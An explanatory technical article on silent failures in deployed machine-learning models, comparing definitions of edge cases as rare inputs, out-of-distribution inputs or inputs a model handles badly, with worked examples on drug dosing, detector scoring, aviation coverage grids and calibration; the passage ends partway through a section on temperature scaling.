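# Edge cases as outliers in a model's inputs and outputs: finding where deployed models fail silently

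## What a silent failure is, and how inputs and outputs can be unusual

A silent failure is a wrong output from a machine-learning model that comes with no error, warning or sign of doubt. Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to stop fraudulent payments, and websites use them to filter abusive comments. Someone usually notices within minutes if a model crashes, but if it returns a plausible but wrong number, the next step in the process uses that number as usual, and people may learn of the mistake only from the harm it does.

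To find these failures before users do, engineers test the model on edge cases, which are inputs that need special attention in testing. They disagree about whether an input is an edge case because it is rare, because the model does poorly on it, or because the model's output doesn't match it. One approach is to treat edge cases as outliers and look for them in inputs and outputs taken together. An outlier is a data point that is far from the data it is compared with, or improbable under that data.

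### A dosing model and its four kinds of case

The input is what the model receives, and the output is what it returns. Features are the numbers that describe an input. Some are direct measurements, such as a patient's weight, and others are computed inside a neural network, often hundreds for a single photograph. The label is the correct answer. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) defines it as the value the model is meant to predict from the input. A failure is a case where the output differs from the label. Output and label are easy to confuse because they usually agree in a good model.

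A hypothetical hospital model recommends a drug dose based on body weight alone. The right dose is 5 mg per kilogram. The model was trained on past prescriptions, most of them for adults between 50 and 100 kg, with a handful for patients around 140 kg and none for patients near 250 kg. It usually recommends the right dose.

When the model recommends 350 mg for a 70 kg patient, the case is ordinary. A 140 kg patient is a rare input, but a recommendation of 700 mg fits the weight, so an alarm that fires on rare weights would interrupt a correct recommendation. If the model recommends 700 mg for a 70 kg patient, the dose is twice the right amount. A check that each value lies within its usual range would miss this error, because both numbers occur in the hospital's records. Only a check that compares the dose with the weight would catch it. If the model recommends 10 mg for a 250 kg patient,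 the weight is unlike any in the records and the dose is 125 times too small.

| | Output ordinary for that input | Output unusual for that input |
|---|---|---|
| **Input ordinary** | 70 kg, 350 mg | 70 kg, 700 mg |
| **Input unusual** | 140 kg, 700 mg | 250 kg, 10 mg |

The columns depend on which features are included in the comparison. If the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, a 70 kg patient with kidney disease might rightly get 100 mg. That dose looks unusual given only the patient's weight, but ordinary given both the weight and a kidney test result.

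A dangerously wrong dose can fall in the grid's ordinary cell. Suppose a nurse types the weight of a 7 kg child as 70 kg. The model recommends 350 mg, ten times the right dose of 35 mg. The case falls in the ordinary cell because its input and output, 70 kg and 350 mg, are the same as the ordinary adult's. No calculation on those two numbers can distinguish the child from the adult.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls blindness to a failure structural if no function of the available signals could reveal it, and incidental if some available signal would reveal it but nobody has set up the check. The child's overdose is a structural case if the dosing system receives only a weight. If the system also has a date of birth, the case is incidental, because a simple comparison of weight with age would have caught the overdose.

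### Why wrong outputs stay unseen

The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can measure a model's accuracy or precision without labelled data. Developers have labels while they build a model, because they collected them for training and testing, but after deployment new inputs often arrive without labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the lack of good reference answers among the main barriers to checking whether a deployed system still works.

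Sometimes there is too much data to label. Paleyes and colleagues give the example of network traffic, where a single fast connection can carry 1.5 million packets a second and someone would have to trace each sampled packet to its source to label it. In other cases, only experts can supply the labels, and they are scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) also notes that in clinical systems, a model's recommendation can change the outcome that would have served as the label.

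Often the label arrives, but late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make; in insurance claims it can last years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how such a delay affects an alarm. Its simulation degraded a mental-health classifier step by step, with a monitor set to fire when precision, the share of the model's positive findings that are correct, dropped by more than 5% from its starting level. With instant labels, the monitor fired soon after the decline began. With the delays usual for mental-health outcomes, months to years, it never fired within the simulated period.

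Solozobov tested whether monitoring the inputs can reveal failures while waiting for labels, using about 590,000 card transactions with deliberately introduced changes and labels withheld for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. Indicators that need no labels detected every change that involved a shift in the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between inputs and labels. The dosing model can fail in the same way. Suppose the manufacturer makes the drug twice as strong, so that the right dose falls to 2.5 mg per kilogram. Every recommendation is now wrong, although neither the patients' weights nor the model's recommendations have changed.

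It is harder to establish how common silent failures are than how they arise. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from public records and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. In one incident, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited six court cases invented by ChatGPT, and the lawyer's own review did not distinguish the invented names from real ones.

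Bajaj's choice of cases limits what we can conclude from the 53%. The cases come from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, and Bajaj selected incidents with documented harm, so minor failures are mostly missing. The sources include the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which is accounting software from 1999, not a machine-learning model. Bajaj also assigned the labels. A second engineer labelled the type of failure for 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but did not check whether the failures had been silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, a type that is silent by definition. Without that type, the count is 14 of 31, or 45%.

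The catalogue also has a gap in the other direction, since it cannot include failures that nobody discovered. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which catalogues failures in the infrastructure that serves language models, argues that silent failures are under-represented in incident records because most operators have nothing in place to detect them. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that which incidents become known depends heavily on news coverage. The catalogue therefore supports only the claim that a large share of publicly known, harmful incidents raised no alert. It does not give a rate for deployed models in general.

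A second catalogue, *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), records 22 incidents in a single production system where a language model acts as an agent. It defines silent failure more broadly, including cases where an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. As the engineers added defences, new failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each in a new form. This is only one system, but its history suggests that a list of past silent failures is a poor guide to the next one.

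### Confidence scores and out-of-distribution inputs

If labels are missing, the obvious substitute is the model's own measure of certainty. A classifier, a model that picks one of a fixed set of classes, supplies one almost for free. Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing model with a classifier that chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose band. As Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, set out for image classifiers, the network first computes features and then combines them into one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

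p(class c) = exp(z_c) / sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k

With logits of 4, 2 and 1 for the three bands, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier returns the low band, and its confidence score is the largest probability, 0.844. The probabilities always add up to 1, even when none of the bands is right for the patient, and one band can still get most of that total.

Many systems automatically accept an output when its confidence score exceeds a threshold and pass the rest to a person, so no one reviews errors with high scores. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines a silent failure as a wrong output that the system accepts. The same error can therefore be silent in one hospital but not in another if their thresholds differ.

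*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts an error as silent when the model's confidence is above 0.8. Sahoo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's features, then added artificial noise to the features to simulate an update to the language model. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to chance on their balanced data, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. They caution that real updates may change the features differently, so the 72% figure may not apply to them, but the experiment does show that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared a range of confidence scores on four tasks and found none that reliably prevented silent failures.

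Some errors happen because an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a source or class that the training data did not cover. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, for instance, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of 100 kinds of object and then gave it handwritten digits. Researchers have mostly treated detecting such inputs as a separate problem from failure detection, which ranks a model's outputs by how likely they are to be wrong.

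An input can be out-of-distribution even when its recorded features are ordinary. If a vet enters the weight of a 70 kg mastiff into the dosing model, the input comes from a species that the records never covered, but its only feature, weight, is entirely ordinary. Conversely, the 140 kg patient is a rare member of the population the model learned from.

### Scoring a detector on ten cases

Researchers compare ways of finding wrong outputs by taking cases with known labels, ranking the outputs from most to least confident, and seeing where the errors fall. Here are ten invented outputs of the dose-band classifier, two of them wrong. Coverage is the share of inputs whose outputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those outputs. Each row gives both for a system that accepts every output down to that row.

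| Rank | Confidence | Output | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.83 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.76 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.69 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 20% |

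With a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts four outputs. It accepts the error at 0.95, which becomes a silent failure, and sends the error at 0.52 to a person. At 50% coverage, the selective risk is 20%, the same as the classifier's error rate with no rejection. Hospital staff would review half the cases without making the other half any more reliable.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking in one number. For failure detection, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Eight right and two wrong outputs make 16 such pairs. The error at rank 3 has two right outputs above it and the error at rank 10 has all eight, so 10 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.625. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Researchers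 also use AUROC for out-of-distribution detection, where each pair has one familiar and one unfamiliar input. A detector with a high AUROC on that task may still fail to find errors on familiar inputs.

AUROC takes no account of how many errors the classifier makes. The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, does. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the formula for n ranked cases, in which the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one:

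AURC = (1/n) × sum over i from 1 to n of (losses among the first i cases / i)

This is the average of the last column, here 0.153, and lower is better. If both errors had been at the bottom of the ranking, the value would be 0.031. A detector that rejects cases at random has an expected selective risk equal to the overall error rate at every coverage, so it would score 0.20 on average. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this baseline. Li and colleagues count every accepted out-of-distribution input as an error, whatever class the model chose, and compute coverage over the familiar inputs only.

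Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors at the top of the ranking. In the ten-case example, the error at rank 3 contributes 0.143 to the total and the error at rank 10 only 0.010. Moving an error from rank 2 to rank 1 would add 0.100, compared with 0.011 for a move from rank 10 to rank 9. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all ten cases instead of by the accepted ones, so that each step up the ranking adds the same 0.01. In their tests with 13 confidence scores, switching to this measure changed the order of the methods on five of six datasets.

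Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is still the natural measure for a hospital that has already fixed its threshold, because it is the chance that an accepted recommendation is wrong. They object to averaging it over thresholds that nobody will use. A hospital that intends to automate 90% of its cases has little reason to care that the selective risk at 30% coverage was 33.3%, yet that one row accounts for more than a fifth of the AURC.

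## The view that an edge case is a rare input

Measuring selective risk or AUROC requires a trained model and a set of labelled cases. If an edge case is an input that the system will rarely receive in use, engineers can start looking for edge cases without a trained model or labelled data.

The hospital could define edge cases as rare inputs before it had a dosing model. Its staff know roughly how much their patients weigh, so they could write down that the model must handle adults from 50 to 100 kg, mark 140 kg as an edge case and set aside test cases at that weight. An outside assessor could compare the list with admission records and count the test cases without running the model. The list would also still apply if the hospital changed models. If the hospital instead defined edge cases as the inputs that its model gets wrong, it would need labels to find them and would have to find them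 again after each retraining.

Experts can also use their knowledge of the domain to list cases that no dataset contains. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) calls such methods knowledge-driven. An engineer who hears that a city is about to allow e-scooters can add them to the list before any test car has filmed one. However, some listed inputs will turn out to be harmless, as 140 kg is for the dosing model.

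### How rare, and compared with what

*Connected and automated mobility* (2023), the British Standards Institution (BSI) vocabulary for self-driving vehicles, defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". A parameter is one measurable condition, such as rainfall or the height of the sun. A corner case is a rare but plausible combination of two or more parameter values. According to the version history in BSI's *Edge case* (2022), the January 2020 definition required conditions that were rare or extreme and that challenged the system's capabilities. By June 2020 BSI had removed the reference to the system, so an assessor can now apply the definition without knowing what the vehicle can do.

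Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, defines edge cases partly by how the system responds. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the system can handle it reasonably and safely. For example, an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway is a corner case, because designers should expect each of these conditions. It is an edge case only if the combination affects the system in some new way. If the vehicle copes without special design work, the combination is not an edge case, however rare it is. A light haze that no human driver would notice can be an edge case if it makes the vehicle's perception fail. Applying this definition in full therefore requires knowing how the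 system responds to the conditions, as well as the conditions themselves.

None of these definitions puts a number on "rare". Koopman, Kane and Black call a situation rare if designers have not captured it but it will occur often enough across a full fleet to cause trouble. Most drivers never encounter something that happens once in 10 million miles, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day will encounter it about every ten days. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that no universal threshold exists, because the right one depends on the system and where it operates. What counts as an edge case also depends on the sensor. A speaker at a European workshop pointed out that an edge case for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not be one for radar (*Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*, compiled by Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues, 2021).

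In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman now counts something as an edge case if it is under-represented in the training data or missing from it, even if it is common in the world. For example, high-visibility vests are an edge case for a vehicle whose training drives avoided construction zones. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) writes that whether people think a situation is rare "is irrelevant".

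An assessor with access to the training data can still check this version by counting examples. But Koopman adds that if a vehicle with no equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This rule goes too far because it would settle by definition whether models fail mainly on inputs that their training data cover poorly, a question that needs measurement.

### Aviation's classes of data

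Aviation engineers define rarity relative to the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system should work. In the 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a domain lists the operating parameters, with the range and distribution of each. An edge case has one parameter whose value is rare in its distribution, and a corner case has at least two such parameters at once. By that wording, Koopman's icy road may not be a corner case, because each condition in it could be common.

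*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same classes but defines an edge case as an input with exactly one parameter at an end of its permitted range. The paper illustrates the classes with a model used during takeoff, whose domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from sea level to 15,000 ft.

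| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, nothing unusual | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Two parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Two limits that cannot occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
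| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain only because it lacks a parameter | Ordinary speed and altitude in unusually warm air |

An input can be an edge case under one definition but not the other. Sea level is the lower limit of the altitude range, so a takeoff there is an edge case for Kaakai and colleagues. It is not one under EASA's definition, because many airports are close to sea level, which makes the value common. An airport at 12,000 ft is rare but well inside the range, so it is an edge case only under EASA's definition.

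An inlier, a wrong value that looks ordinary, is the most dangerous case for anyone who relies on rarity. For example, an aircraft is at 20,000 ft, far above the takeoff domain, but a scaling error during data preparation drops a zero. The model receives 2,000 ft, an ordinary takeoff altitude, and computes a control setting for the wrong height. A check on the true altitude would reject the input, but the recorded value passes every check on range or rarity. The same problem occurs when a nurse enters a 7 kg child's weight as 70 kg. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with an independent or dissimilar source, which works only if the same error has not corrupted that source.

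A novelty is hard to detect because it involves a parameter missing from the system's domain. If the domain includes only speed and altitude, the system has no temperature value to check, and a full set of tests over speed and altitude will look complete even though it omits temperature. Once engineers discover the gap, they can add temperature to the domain, and that case is no longer a novelty.

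### Listing parameters and showing coverage

Engineers who test according to this view list the parameters, set a range for each, and show that their test data cover the ranges in combination. EASA's guidance calls for test data that cover the whole operational design domain, though EASA presents the guidance as a first set of objectives, not as definitive rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that formal rulemaking began with a proposal in November 2025.

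The guidance does not fix a procedure for demonstrating coverage. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose one. They work at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, and their method has five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
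2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from statistics.
3. Turn those dependences into rules that exclude impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Divide each parameter's range into intervals, with finer ones where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of intervals, called cells here, that contain at least one test case, and list the empty ones as new tests to run.

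Coverage is the number of occupied cells divided by the number of cells left after the exclusions, and the method requires 100% coverage.

They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has five parameters: the altitude difference between the aircraft (100 intervals), each aircraft's vertical speed (32 intervals each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60) and the system's previous advice (9). The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

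Stefani and colleagues first reduced the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed to a single interval each, which left 192,000 cells. Next they applied physics. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, or 53.3 ft per second, and a near-collision means a vertical gap under 100 ft. With t seconds left, only altitude differences up to this limit can still end in a near-collision:

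largest relevant difference = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × t) feet

At 10 seconds the limit is 633 ft, so a difference of 1,000 ft needs no test. Encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically were also removed, leaving 76,416 cells.

The test data came from earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million records. These occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), and only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%), so more than two thirds of the occupied cells were ones the rules had excluded. Those simulations weren't designed for coverage, but the result shows that the number of test records is a poor measure of the range of conditions tested.

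Stefani and colleagues state that the cut from 192,000 to 76,416 cells preserves every safety-relevant combination. The much larger earlier cut has no such guarantee. In their simulations the other aircraft always flew level, so even full coverage of the remaining cells would miss every encounter in which that aircraft climbs or descends.

That cut was tempting because the number of cells multiplies with each parameter. With ten intervals per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 cells and ten give 10 billion. At one test per second, filling 10 billion cells would take about 317 years. Halving the width of every interval would multiply the work by 1,024. Wider intervals mean fewer cells but can hide a dangerous region inside an occupied cell. Engineers could also exclude improbable combinations, if the certifying authority agrees, but this would discard some of the rare inputs they set out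 to find.

A full grid would still cover only the parameters on the list. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) illustrates how many kinds of surprise a list might miss. Suppose a vehicle meets one unsafe surprise per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will reveal each kind about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal about 1% of them. Fixing all of those would increase the average distance between surprises only from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Koopman expects real roads to have a long tail of such rare surprises.

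Coverage also doesn't measure whether the output was right. A cell counts as covered once one test falls inside it, even if VerticalCAS gave the wrong advice in that test. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Two ways to measure how unusual an input is

Engineers can use a grid to cover combinations of altitude and speed, but they can't list all the parameters of a photograph. They can instead measure how far a new input lies from the training data. They usually compare features computed by a neural network rather than raw pixels, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of the pixel values but not the scene.

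Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data, taking into account how the features vary together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of the input's features, μ is the average of each feature over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each feature and the extent to which each pair rises and falls together. To compute D, subtract the average from the input, weight the differences by the inverse of Σ, and take the square root. For two features, let a and b be their differences from the average in standard deviations, and r their correlation. The formula then becomes:

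D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the hospital adds height to the dosing model's input. Its patients average 75 kg and 170 cm, with standard deviations of 10 kg and 10 cm and a correlation of 0.6. A patient of 90 kg and 185 cm is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, so D² = 1.8 / 0.64 = 2.81 and D = 1.68. A patient of 90 kg and 155 cm is equally far from average on each measurement, but D² = 7.2 / 0.64 = 11.25 and D = 3.35. Checking weight and height separately would treat the two patients alike, but D is twice as large for the shorter patient because heavy people tend to be tall.

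The formula works poorly when the training data form several clusters, because the average can fall in the empty space between them. Koopman describes a vehicle that was trained on dry and wet roads and then encounters a damp one. Suppose one feature measures wetness, with values of 1, 2 and 3 for the dry training roads and 11, 12 and 13 for the wet ones. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 5.07. A damp road at 7 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the score for a perfectly typical input, even though the nearest training examples are at 3 and 11.

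The distance to the k-th nearest training example avoids this problem. Engineers compute and store the features of every training example. For a new input, they measure the distance to each stored example, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest:

d(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest training example. Choosing a k above 1 prevents one stray example from making a strange input look familiar. With k = 2, the damp road's nearest examples are at 3 and 11, both 4 away, so its distance is 4.

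| New road | Feature | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 2nd nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Damp | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Flooded | 30 | 4.54 | 18 |

Both detectors flag the flooded road, but only the nearest-neighbour distance flags the damp one. However, nearest-neighbour distance requires storing and searching the training features, whereas Mahalanobis distance requires only an average and a matrix. Engineers can also make Mahalanobis distance less likely to miss inputs like the damp road by computing a separate average for each class or cluster.

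Engineers must choose the distance at which an alarm fires. A common choice is the distance that 95% of ordinary inputs stay below, which requires no labels but produces false alarms on one ordinary input in twenty. Using features from a neural network removes part of this view's original appeal, because engineers must train the network first. The distances also depend on what the features capture. For example, if weight is the only feature, the distance between a 70 kg mastiff and a 70 kg person is zero.

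### Replacing scenario lists with a distribution

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that such distances should replace lists of difficult scenarios. They think the lists reflect what people find difficult rather than what a model's training data contain. They cite an earlier taxonomy that counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial self-driving systems operate only in traffic jams.

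They use "corner case" for what other authors call an edge case, and define it as a new input x with label y for which

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of inputs and labels in the training data. They distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case, part of the scene has a label that the training data lack, such as an aeroplane on a street, while the image as a whole looks familiar. In a covariate corner case, the whole image looks unfamiliar but the labels are known, as when fog covers an ordinary street. Adding foggy images to the training data removes fog from the corner cases, so the definition follows the data automatically.

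For the covariate type, Schmidt and colleagues took a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs without adverse weather, and averaged its features over each image. They scored each image by the squared distance from its average to that of the 50th nearest training image. This nearest-neighbour detector separated Cityscapes from photographs of Indian roads with an AUROC of 0.998, and from a collection taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness with 0.999. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the training data as several overlapping clusters, did about as well. Averaging the uncertainty of two networks over each image did far worse, with AUROCs from 0.10 to 0.70. A value below 0.5 means the familiar images usually got the higher uncertainty.

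The near-perfect scores probably overstate the detectors' performance, because those collections differ from Cityscapes in camera and location as well as weather, and a detector could tell them apart by any of these differences. When the test images were Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog, the nearest-neighbour AUROC dropped to 0.85. In a separate test of fog density, the Gaussian mixture's AUROC was 0.68 for the lightest fog and 0.985 for the densest. Schmidt and colleagues add that light fog also reduces the networks' accuracy less.

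The definition is less objective than it looks. Whether P(x, y) is "approximately zero" depends on the features and on the method used to estimate the density. For example, almost any new photograph differs from every training photograph in some pixel, so counting exact matches would give it a probability of zero. The definition also leaves the threshold open, as the vocabularies did with "rare".

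The formula covers inputs and labels together, so it also includes cases that fit neither of the two types. Suppose the manufacturer of the hospital's drug halves its strength, so that a 50 kg patient now needs 500 mg. The records contain many 50 kg patients and many 500 mg doses, but never the two together. P(x, y) is close to zero, but the case is neither semantic nor covariate, because the weight and the dose are each familiar. A detector that measures only the input would not flag this patient.

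## The view that an edge case is an input the model handles badly

The 50 kg patient matters to the hospital because the model would recommend 250 mg, half of what the weaker drug requires. The underdose matters just as much to the patient whether or not 50 kg is a common weight. Engineers who define edge cases by performance start from that error and only then ask whether the input was unusual in any way.

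Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, defines an outlier as an example that differs significantly from other examples, and an edge case as one on which a model does significantly worse than on others. A pedestrian crossing a motorway is an outlier, but isn't an edge case if a self-driving car detects the person and responds appropriately.

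The main argument for this definition is that testing costs money, because someone has to find or stage each test case and establish the right answer. Testing rare weights would use part of the budget on a 140 kg patient whom the dosing model already handles, and would miss the 70 kg patient for whom it recommends 700 mg. A list of the model's errors would leave out the first patient and include the second. Huyen adds that engineers can sometimes drop outliers from the training data to help a model learn, but usually can't ignore them once the model is in use. A self-driving car, for example, still has to respond to an unusual pedestrian.

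Keeping "outlier" and "edge case" separate also avoids the problem with Koopman's rule about vehicle mistakes, because engineers can count how many outliers are edge cases and how many edge cases are outliers. But the notes aren't entirely consistent on this point, since they also describe edge cases as samples so extreme that they cause catastrophic mistakes. That description would exclude an ordinary 70 kg patient who gets a wrong dose.

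The word "catastrophic" refers to the severity of an error, which an error rate leaves out. Huyen asks whether readers would use a car that drove them safely 99.99% of the time but might kill or permanently injure them the other 0.01%. Someone who took two trips a day would face such a trip about once every 14 years. Many people would refuse the car even though few models are right that often, so a definition based on performance has to account for how much each error matters.

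### Expected loss, weighted by importance

Definitions of edge cases in machine learning, many of which use the name corner case, fall into four groups.

| What makes an input an edge case | Example |
|---|---|
| The model makes an error on it | A detector reports a real pedestrian where a car carries an advertisement with a picture of a person |
| It matters to the task | A cyclist a few metres ahead, as opposed to one far away |
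| It is new or anomalous | A road under snow, for a model that has never processed one |
| Training on it would improve the model | A three-wheeler, for a model that confuses it with cars and motorbikes |

One definition combines error, importance and the prospect of improvement, and counts novelty only where it leads to error. An input x is an edge case if its expected loss, weighted by importance, exceeds a threshold τ:

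sum over all labels y of [p(y | x) × w(x, y, c) × loss(ŷ, y)] > τ

Here ŷ is the model's output, and y is a possible correct label. The loss is the penalty for returning ŷ when y is correct. The simplest version, 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Nobody knows the correct label in advance, so the formula averages over the possible labels using their probabilities given the input, p(y | x). The weight w is how much a mistake would matter. It can depend on the input, the label and the context c, which is information outside the input, such as which ward a patient is in.

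With 0-1 loss and the same weight for every label, the sum reduces to w × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the class the model returned. Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 5 to patients in intensive care, where a wrong dose does more harm, and a weight of 1 to everyone else. It sets τ at 0.4 and takes p from the dose-band classifier's own softmax probabilities.

| Patient | Output | p | Expected loss | Weight | Weighted loss | Above 0.4? |
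|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| General ward | right | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | No |
| General ward | right | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Intensive care | wrong | 0.99 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | No |

The two patients at 0.90 differ only in their ward, but only the one in intensive care is an edge case. In effect, the hospital requires a higher probability where mistakes are more serious: at least 1 − 0.4/5 = 0.92 in intensive care and 0.60 elsewhere. These limits depend on the weights and threshold it chose, so another hospital with the same model and patients could have different edge cases.

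The formula also picks out some inputs on which no amount of training would reduce the model's error. Suppose a patient's weight falls on the boundary between the low and medium bands, and doctors who see such patients choose each band half the time. Whichever band the model returns, its expected loss is 0.5. If edge cases are meant to be inputs on which more training data would help, this patient doesn't qualify, but has the same score as a patient the model hasn't learned to handle. Engineers need further evidence to distinguish the two, such as whether the error rate on similar patients falls as they add training data.

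### When the loss comes from the model's own probabilities

The hospital can compute the loss directly when it has labels, as it does for a test set. After deployment it has to estimate p(y | x), and the obvious substitute is the softmax probability. Using it gave the last patient in the table a score of 0.05. The output was wrong, so the actual loss was 1 and the weighted loss was 5, a hundred times the estimate.

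An overconfident model's edge cases are therefore hard to find with this score, because the errors it makes with the most confidence get the lowest scores. In Sahoo and colleagues' noise experiment, for example, most of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so with a weight of 1 they would score below 0.2.

Supporters of the definition can reply that engineers should correct the probabilities before using them. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the condition for perfect calibration, which must hold at every confidence level t:

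probability that the output is right, given a confidence of t = t

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of its outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Engineers sort outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. The ten outputs from the selective risk example had a mean confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.80, so with a single bin the error is only 0.01. If one bin holds the four outputs above 0.90 and another holds the remaining six, the gaps are 0.205 and 0.12, and the error rises to 0.154. The top bin is overconfident and the bottom one is underconfident, so their gaps cancel out in a single bin. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that the measure can be substantially biased and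 depends on the choice of bins.

Even perfect calibration may not help to find individual errors. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model can be perfectly calibrated without providing any information about which outputs are wrong. For example, a dose-band classifier that is right for 80% of patients is perfectly calibrated if it gives every output a confidence of 0.80. Its weighted loss would be 1.0 for every patient in intensive care and 0.2 for everyone else, so the hospital would flag all the intensive care patients and no others.

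### Temperature scaling, and why it weakens when the data change

Temperature scaling is the most widely used correction after training, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026). It divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. With T = 2, the dose-band classifier's earlier logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. The model still returns the low band, but its confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629. For a patient with a weight of 2, the weighted loss rises from 0.31 to 0.74, crossing the threshold of 0.4. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which corrects an underconfident model.

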